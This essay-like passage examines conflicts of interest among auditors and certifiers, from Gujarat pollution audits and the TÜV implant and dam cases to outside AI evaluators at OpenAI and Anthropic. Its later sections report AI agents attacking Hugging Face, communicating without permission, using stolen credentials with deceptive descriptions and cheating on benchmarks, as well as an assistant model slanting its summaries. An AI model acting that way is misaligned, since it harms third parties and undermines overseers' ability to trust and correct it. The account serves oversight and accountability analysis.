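So Gujarat adopted a version of the scheme that the trial never tested. One objection to the Franken amendment, which would have assigned credit rating agencies to mortgage securities, was that assessors with guaranteed work would stop trying. The auditors in the trial had guaranteed work and became more accurate, but they were also subject to back-checks and could later earn a bonus. Under Gujarat's permanent scheme, auditors have little reason to please the plant, but they also have little reason to do the measurements.

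The audits appear to have remained poor. CAG of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by the national government's auditor, examined 26 pollution audits of large plants from 2017 to 2019. Air pollution figures in the audits did not match those from the board's inspections or from automatic monitors. Only six of the audits calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. The chapter doesn't report whether the mismatches favoured the plants, so they may reflect carelessness more than bias. The public couldn't check this because the board did not publish the audits. In 2018 the state cut the board's authorised posts from 728 to 505, although the number of permits the board had granted had more than tripled since 2008.

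Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's model but had not adopted it by 2019. National rules have since adopted part of it. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which require auditors to be assigned to projects at random. But another clause mentions audits that the company assigns, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. In December 2026, India Briefing's *India's Environment Audit Rules* (2026) advised businesses on how to prepare for the rules.

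If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students, objects that this makes the private audit merely advisory, and that the rules don't require anyone to publish the audits. The first objection seems weaker, because an official who visits the plant and can overrule the auditor is a kind of back-check, provided that visits happen often enough and that officials are harder to influence than auditors. Publication would help outsiders judge both.

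### Emissions tests in New York

Car emissions tests in New York State offer evidence from a much larger market, in which drivers can still choose which private garage tests their car. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car, which means a higher q in the inequality. Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so this evidence is weaker than Gujarat's, but the lost customers support the explanation that garages were lenient to keep business. Competition among credit rating agencies may also have made ratings of mortgage securities more lenient.

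In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, two of the same researchers, Pierce and Snyder, found a pattern like the bunching in Gujarat. The number of car test results drops abruptly at the legal limit. When the state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to corrupt a service when rules restrict competition on price. If all garages charge about the same, an easy pass is one of the few ways a garage can attract drivers. The same could happen if a reform copied Gujarat's fixed fees but still let clients choose the assessor. The fees would stop clients from driving the price below the cost of honest work, but they may encourage assessors to compete on leniency instead.

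### Carbon offsets

A carbon offset is a credit for emissions that a project has supposedly prevented, for example by protecting a forest that someone would otherwise have cut down. A company can buy credits instead of reducing its own emissions. Before a registry issues the credits, an auditor has to approve the project, and the project's developer chooses and pays that auditor.

Giles and Coglianese write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (*Science*, 2025) that more than 80% of issued credits may not represent real reductions. They doubt that better use of auditors under the present arrangement can restore trust. They blame "economic incentives and an unconscious bias" towards the client, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025).

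Their evidence comes from 95 projects that earlier research had found to exaggerate their benefits, all registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry. *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (Transparency International U.S., 2025) reports that 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had approved at least one of these projects. Giles called this "evidence of a structural problem" in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025).

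The figure suggests that the problem goes beyond a few rogue firms, but it is weak evidence of how often auditors make mistakes. The researchers picked projects already known to be bad and counted every auditor with at least one failure. An auditor that wrongly approves only one project in 20 has a 64% chance of making at least one such mistake over 20 projects. The estimate that most credits are hollow is stronger evidence that audits are failing, although it too comes largely from projects that attracted close scrutiny.

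The Gujarat trial suggests that a registry could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and paying them a fixed fee. Back-checks would be much harder, because a credit depends on what would have happened without the project, which no instrument can measure. A second auditor could return to the forest and count the trees, but that would only expose an auditor who had never gone, not one who had accepted the developer's claim that loggers were about to arrive. The researchers who first flagged the 95 projects did something closer to a back-check, but only after auditors had approved the projects.

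## Certifiers of breast implants and a mining dam

In the European Union, a private certifier must approve a breast implant before it can be sold. Member states authorise these certifiers, called notified bodies, to check products against EU law, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. In Brazil, mining companies similarly hire engineering firms to declare their dams stable. Two German firms, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD, gave approvals that preceded disasters in these industries. They are separate companies, but both grew out of associations that inspected steam boilers for the boilers' owners.

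### What TÜV Rheinland checked

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone that was seven times cheaper than medical-grade gel, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland* (2017). The implants ruptured unusually often. French inspectors discovered the cheap gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* reports that up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries had PIP implants.

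TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body. Under the EU directive then in force, it had to examine the implant's design and PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making implants and keeping records. It then had to return periodically to check that PIP was following those procedures. Reviewing procedures can be a sensible use of a certifier's time, because good ones improve the quality of every implant, whereas a laboratory can test only a few. But it works only if the factory does what its documents describe.

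The firm visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, according to a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU. In those years it never had an implant tested and never looked at PIP's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to French police that he had told staff to hide the industrial silicone from the inspectors. A French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

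Checking the purchase records could have exposed him. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each. It needs 30 tonnes of gel, so if its only approved supplier delivered 10 tonnes, most of the gel must have come from somewhere else. These figures are invented, but DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that French appeal judges later faulted TÜV Rheinland for missing this kind of "obvious discrepancy".

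### Was the certifier liable?

A German woman with PIP implants sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017 the CJEU told the German courts that a notified body had no general duty to test devices, read business records or make surprise visits, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the woman's claim that June, according to DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017).

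This standard is circular because the certifier had no general duty to read PIP's purchase records until it had evidence against PIP, and some of the best evidence was in those records. Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* notes that the judges also required notified bodies to act "with all due diligence", which leaves national courts some room to decide what a careful certifier would have noticed.

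French courts used that discretion differently, though they disagreed at first. In 2015 an appeals court cleared TÜV Rheinland, which said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants (DW, *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants*, 2015). But in February 2021 the appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered the firm to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women. Three months later a Paris appeals court also found it negligent, in a case brought by 2,700 women (Reuters, *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal*, 2021). TÜV Rheinland responded that others were to blame.

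In February 2023, the Aix court awarded thirteen women larger sums, between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each. The average was €16,555, and the women's lawyers expected the decision to guide other cases (Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023)). If all 13,000 women received that average, the total would be about €215 million. A loss of that size should make a certifier more careful, but the court made these awards 13 years after the fraud came to light.

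### The 2017 medical device rules

The EU replaced the old directive with a regulation in 2017, and most of the new rules took effect in May 2021. A notified body must now audit the manufacturer at least once a year. At least once every five years, it must also visit unannounced and test a sample of the devices or of the materials in production. For the riskiest devices, which include breast implants, the regulation also calls for checks, where appropriate, that the quantity of material the manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made. Such a check would have made it much harder for PIP to hide its fraud.

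The rules for certifiers also changed. A lead auditor generally may not work on the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. National authorities monitor notified bodies every year and periodically re-examine each one in full with experts from the European Commission and other member states. Previously, a single country could approve a lax certifier whose certificates were then valid across the EU.

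Five years is still a long time between surprise visits. PIP made the implants between 2001 and 2010, so a certifier doing the minimum would have visited unannounced about twice. In 2013 the Commission recommended a surprise visit at least every three years. The manufacturer also still chooses and pays its notified body, so the reform mostly raises the chance of finding a fault and does less to reduce the certifier's reasons to overlook one.

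### What TÜV SÜD's engineers knew

On 25 January 2019 a dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in south-eastern Brazil. It held back tailings, the wet waste left from processing ore, and the mud killed 270 people. The toll is often given as 272, which includes two unborn babies, as Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) explains. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) by ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supports the victims' families.

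The dispute centres on the dam's factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it. At 1.0 the dam is on the point of failing. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3 for liquefaction, in which wet tailings suddenly lose their strength and flow like a liquid. The margin matters because engineers can only estimate how strong the tailings are. If the tailings are 10% weaker than estimated, a dam with a calculated factor of 1.3 has a true factor of 1.17 and still stands, but one with a calculated factor of 1.09 has a true factor of 0.98 and fails.

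In late 2017 another consultancy, Potamos, calculated a safety factor of about 1.06. State prosecutors in Brazil allege that Potamos would not accept a standard low enough for the dam to pass, and that Vale then moved the work to TÜV SÜD. In May 2018 a TÜV SÜD engineer told colleagues by email that the dam would probably not reach 1.3, and that strictly speaking the firm could not sign the declaration. He expected Vale to press them on whether they would sign. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 and declared the dam stable in June and again in September.

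Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* describes the allegation that the engineers switched to faulty calculation methods when the dam did not reach the required safety factor. The alleged motive was to keep Vale as a client, according to the same organisation's *TÜV SÜD & Vale criminal lawsuit*. Prosecutors also object that TÜV SÜD was consulting for Vale while certifying its dams. Since 2002, the United States has limited the consulting that auditors can do for the companies they audit.

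If the prosecutors are right, Vale engaged in an especially dangerous kind of assessor shopping, because it already had an unfavourable calculation that the people living below the dam could not have known about.

### TÜV SÜD's defence and the trials

TÜV SÜD denies responsibility and has argued that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time (Knauth, 2026, *Unfall*). The argument has some force, because Brazil's mining regulator made 1.3 a legal minimum for this kind of calculation only after the collapse. An engineer's early doubts also don't prove that the final declaration was insincere, since people can change their minds as they do more work. But the claimants' lawyer, Jan Erik Spangenberg, says the decision to certify came immediately after Brazilian staff presented their concerns to a German engineer. If so, there was little time for new evidence to change anyone's mind.

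The cause of the collapse is also disputed. A study for Brazilian federal prosecutors concluded that drilling into the dam triggered the collapse. This could affect who is legally to blame for the deaths, but a low factor of safety leaves a dam vulnerable to such disturbances.

No court had settled these questions by early December 2026. The criminal trial in Brazil opened in February with 15 defendants, 11 who had worked for Vale and four for TÜV SÜD. Agência Brasil (2026) reported in January that the court planned to hear witnesses and defendants until May 2027, after which the judge may send the case to a jury. In April a higher court revived the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, according to Agência Brasil (2026). Three TÜV SÜD engineers asked the same court in June to end the prosecution, according to Costa (2026) in *Brumadinho*. In another appeal, the court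 unanimously rejected one defendant's argument that a federal police report had undermined the charges, according to the federal prosecutors' bulletin, MPF's *Informativo Nucrim 05 2026* (2026).

In Munich, about 1,500 survivors, relatives and local governments are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. The court began hearing three engineers as witnesses on 2 December. It must also decide whether the German parent company is responsible for what happened at its Brazilian subsidiary, and the technical reports the court had ordered were still missing in late November, according to KNA (2026), in *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*.

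Munich prosecutors have been investigating one German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. They said in May that they expected to finish by early 2027. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* warns that the time limit for the charge expires in January 2029.

### Different failures need different remedies

TÜV Rheinland apparently did not know about the industrial silicone. Even if someone other than the manufacturer had appointed it and paid it a generous fixed fee, it would still have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and ignored the purchase records. The remedy is surprise visits, laboratory tests and comparisons between records that a dishonest company would struggle to falsify consistently.

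Surprise visits would have added little at Brumadinho, because the engineers had already calculated a worryingly low factor of safety. It might have helped to bar a dam's owner from replacing a consultant without telling the regulator why, or to require consultants to report an inadequate factor of safety directly to the authorities. Either rule would have made it less useful for Vale to find a more agreeable firm. The regulator could also have appointed a second engineer to repeat the calculation, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the pollution auditors' measurements.

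A fixed minimum also helps. While the acceptable safety factor was open to argument, TÜV SÜD could defend 1.09 as a professional judgement. With a legal minimum of 1.3, an engineer who wants to approve the same dam has to misstate the result or use a method that another engineer can challenge. The minimum also gives an honest engineer a rule to cite when a client complains.

The two cases differ less sharply than they appear to. A certifier that searches storerooms and reads invoices costs more and annoys its clients, so commercial pressure can also lead it to look narrowly without anyone asking it to lie. Whether or not TÜV Rheinland reasoned this way, manufacturers might prefer a certifier that does only what the law requires. If TÜV SÜD's engineers persuaded themselves that 1.09 was safe, their case would resemble the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe in company auditors.

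### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends the use of notified bodies to some AI systems, but lets most developers of "high-risk" systems assess themselves. The rules depend on what the system is for.

| AI system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Part of a product that already needs outside certification, such as many medical devices | The product's notified body, which checks the AI requirements too |
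| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied official EU standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where outside assessment applies | A public authority in place of a private notified body |
| Other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | The developer |
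| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | No notified body; separate duties apply, with a voluntary code of practice |

A developer that assesses itself must check its own quality system and technical documents against the Act and sign a declaration that its AI system complies. So an AI system that helps decide who gets a job or a loan can go on sale without any outsider examining it. Frontier developers' main models don't need a notified body either, although a company that builds one of those models into a medical device may need a notified body for the device.

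Where the Act does require a notified body, it gives the assessor far more access than most AI evaluators get. The notified body can examine the data used to train and test the system, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if the developer's are inadequate. If it has exhausted other reasonable means, it can also demand access to the trained model itself, including its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

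The Act's independence rules cover some of what allegedly went wrong at Brumadinho. A notified body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body and its assessors may not help design or market such systems, and the body may not sell consulting that could compromise its judgement. It must also carry liability insurance, unless its member state takes on the liability.

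To limit assessor shopping, the Act makes a developer declare that it has not filed the same application with another notified body. Notified bodies must also tell one another which quality systems they have refused to approve. But the developer still chooses the notified body, and these rules don't stop it from asking informally, before it applies, which one is likely to be easiest.

Protection against deception like PIP's looks weaker. The Act requires periodic audits of the developer's quality system but doesn't expressly require surprise audits, as the medical device rules do. A dishonest developer could submit one version of its software and sell another. Surprise checks would often be cheaper for AI than for implants, because an assessor could use an online system as an ordinary customer and compare its behaviour with the certified version's.

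The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products. Amendments in 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, after work on the technical standards fell behind schedule. The standards matter especially for biometric systems, because a developer that cannot yet follow them in full has to go to a notified body.

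## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

EU law lets a notified body demand evidence from the developer it checks, but evaluators who worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 had to negotiate for it. Both companies also kept the right to remove material from published reports. METR, which did much of this work, takes no payment from the developers it assesses, so its reports offer some evidence on whether an assessor can be independent when it needs a company's cooperation but not its money.

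### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms and findings. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and the third was Redwood's chief scientist.

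METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits to analyse the evidence with OpenAI's models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days. The credits covered computing, not salaries, so they were not really a fee, but the investigation could not have covered so much evidence without them. OpenAI also controlled how quickly the investigators could use the models. At their request, it raised the limit from 40 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

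The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. In their first draft, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and in their second they pointed out gaps in it. OpenAI invited them back for two more days after each draft. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the attack, so they provided little evidence about agents that knew of the attack and stayed out of it.

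On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some the investigators had already seen. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, tried to trace each one to its author, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. If they had stopped after two days, they could not have said how complete their evidence was. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra visits, but it could have refused them.

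### What the agreement left out

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had been communicating without permission since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then, which the transcripts and Hugging Face's account support. The investigators could not check OpenAI's reason for the start date because that was out of scope.

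Six of the seven questions in the agreement resembled ones that METR had published a day earlier in a post about how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The answer could shift some blame away from OpenAI, but the question was fair, and the investigators found that impossible tasks in the benchmark had driven many agents to look for ways to cheat.

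METR's earlier post had also proposed asking whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement let the investigators assess what the agents had done, but it excluded all three of these questions, as well as OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

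Their access had similar limits. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 excerpts of agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how the unreleased model was trained and used. According to a statement on the first page, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

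OpenAI commented on more than confidentiality, and the investigators say they responded by making corrections and changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes may have improved the report, since people who know a subject well often catch mistakes, but readers can allow for a missing figure more easily than for a softer tone.

### Using OpenAI's model to investigate OpenAI

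Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They could only spot-check the resulting analysis, which was well over a thousand pages long.

Some of the assistants' work was wrong. One assistant left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to side with the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and the assistant's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but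 they say they might not have detected a lie.

This problem differs from a conflict of interest among the investigators, because even an honest person who relies on a slanted summary will pass on the slant. Another developer's model would have had no connection with the attacking agents, though OpenAI might not have let a competitor's system read its transcripts. That model could also have made the same mistakes, since the investigators had also found AI agents unreliable at this kind of analysis in earlier work. They argue that they could only have studied so much evidence in the time they had with AI assistance, which is probably true, but OpenAI set that time limit in its invitations.

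### Pressure without payment

In a footnote, the investigators describe the pressure they felt. METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and they worried that a harsh report on OpenAI would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting ...", but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

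In the inequality used earlier, V is the value of the client's future business. METR had no fee to lose, but it could lose future access, which a company can also withhold from other evaluators. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so the credits from OpenAI were worth less than 0.6% of what donors had promised. Donors could easily replace those credits, but not OpenAI's transcripts.

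The footnote also describes a motive that the inequality does not capture well. An evaluator might soften a report because it sincerely believes that more incidents will come to light if companies don't regret cooperating. That belief could be correct, but it is a reason for leniency in every case, and it can be tested only if companies withhold cooperation. Moore and colleagues describe how company auditors drifted towards their clients through a series of concessions that each looked reasonable. Their account applies here even though nobody paid METR.

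Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Stephen Casper, objected to the arrangement's limits. One objection is that a company chose the dates, questions and data for an inquiry into its own failure, and the resulting independent report could not cover how the company had managed the risk. Another is that a first case tends to become a model for later ones. The investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent, and other companies may copy its restrictions along with its openness.

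The case for accepting the terms is that OpenAI's report would probably have been the only one otherwise. OpenAI published its 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the agents had received and all of their messages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), was disappointed by OpenAI's report and found the outside one far more revealing. Investigators who arrived months later might also have found less evidence and fewer staff who remembered the details.

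METR seems right that the work was worth doing, because it told the public much more about the agents than OpenAI had. But Mowshowitz thought the biggest omission from OpenAI's report was any reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture, and the agreement also kept the outside evaluators from examining much of that subject. So after two reports totalling 128 pages, the public still had no independent account of how OpenAI had behaved.

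### From employee-level access to the November pilots

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Anthropic then hired Accenture and agreed to pay for the work itself.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that they have access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. The table shows the main terms. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training.

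| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help monitor and correct it | Model internals, which its researchers study with Goodfire's own tools | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
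| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures OpenAI's own checks may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits; its standard policy is to take no payment |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of scores | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | Six weeks from early December; no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs; public results on released models only |

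The four assessors have different roles. Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers make their models safer, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a possible sale that large would be a far greater temptation than any assessment fee. Apollo Research has its own product, a monitoring tool called Watcher, so the developers it assesses are also potential customers.

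OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for the pilots. These address the job offers that can influence individual evaluators even when their employer takes no money. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company that shares secrets needs a check like this, but OpenAI could also use it to turn away a critic. Transluce could complain to OpenAI's executives if that happened.

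The assessors don't have the same role as employees and don't claim to. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling other promises, made under the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's. OpenAI told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

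OpenAI had also tried to shape the field before it signed the agreements. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that developers should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a company misjudged a risk, because a patch can't fix a misjudgment.

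### Talking to employees

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

Apollo Research can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its staff have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to more people and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

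That second procedure, called attestation, restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Apollo must either establish the information independently or have OpenAI formally confirm it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report the gap if it can verify it in the logs. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI to confirm the engineer's remark. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

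The rule has a legitimate purpose, because employees can be wrong or know only part of a story. But OpenAI also learns from it which subjects its staff have been discussing, and in a small team that may be enough to identify the speaker. An engineer who expects this may say less. OpenAI has also dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR, which the three dispute. Whoever is right, the dismissals give other employees a reason to be careful with outsiders. An approved channel protects the employees who use it, but this helps only if OpenAI approves the ones who have something to report.

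### Apollo's right to describe its limits

Before the pilot, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. Testers had usually seen a model only in its final form, shortly before release. A test at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

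Seven weeks later, Apollo Research accepted more limited terms from OpenAI. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" and calls it essential to the pilot that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo immediately used that freedom to disclose the rules on talking to employees. In further posts, which Mowshowitz quotes, it said that its reports would list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

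An evaluator's right to describe the limits on its access gives a developer some reason to grant more, since the evaluator can publish a refusal. Transluce will likewise publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. But readers still have to interpret a refusal to share records, which could mean that the records were damaging, that they contained trade secrets, or that nobody had time to prepare them.

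Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and explaining this restriction doesn't overcome it. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could not tell the public.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings without redactions and can hear disputes about access and redactions. Transluce can therefore raise problems with people other than the managers whose work it is assessing, although the committee isn't an outside body, because the Foundation controls the company. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

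### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's longest assessment of 2026 examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a developer that uses its models to help build better ones could improve them faster than anyone can test them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

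METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The table gives the main estimates as multiples of the earlier rate.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
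| The same, under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's models progressed almost as much in one year as they previously would have in two. The other figure, 1.4, may be lower because Anthropic underestimated its older models, which would make the recent growth look too fast. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, in which case the comparison understates their progress.

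METR ruled out faster growth in computing as the explanation for the current acceleration and attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI, though it called that guess very uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work. He adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR's visit began before Amodei's September promise, so it can't show whether Anthropic has kept that promise.

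### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had addressed the same subject in an August risk report, published with redactions. In the public version, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From other numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

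The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it was a poor guide to what Anthropic believed because a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Similarly, if a company thinks there is a 40% chance it has crossed some line, "not yet" is its best short answer, but that would alarm people much less than the 40% estimate.

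The difference affects how worried an outsider should have been. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have compared it with the private one and would have had to trust the company's summary. This may be the best argument so far for embedded assessment.

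### What the redactions cost

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

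Anthropic's reason is plausible. Competitors would want a detailed record of what has sped up its research, and METR itself might not want to spread that information. The missing pages don't necessarily contain bad news.

How suspicious readers should be of a redaction depends on how readily the company also removes evidence that isn't embarrassing. Suppose half of the evidence in a report is embarrassing to the developer and half is not. If the developer removes 60% of the embarrassing half and 20% of the rest, then three-quarters of what it removed is embarrassing. If it removes the same share of both, the redacted evidence is no more likely to be embarrassing than the rest. METR can tell which case applies to its report because it has seen everything, but readers can't. METR's right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material gives them some protection.

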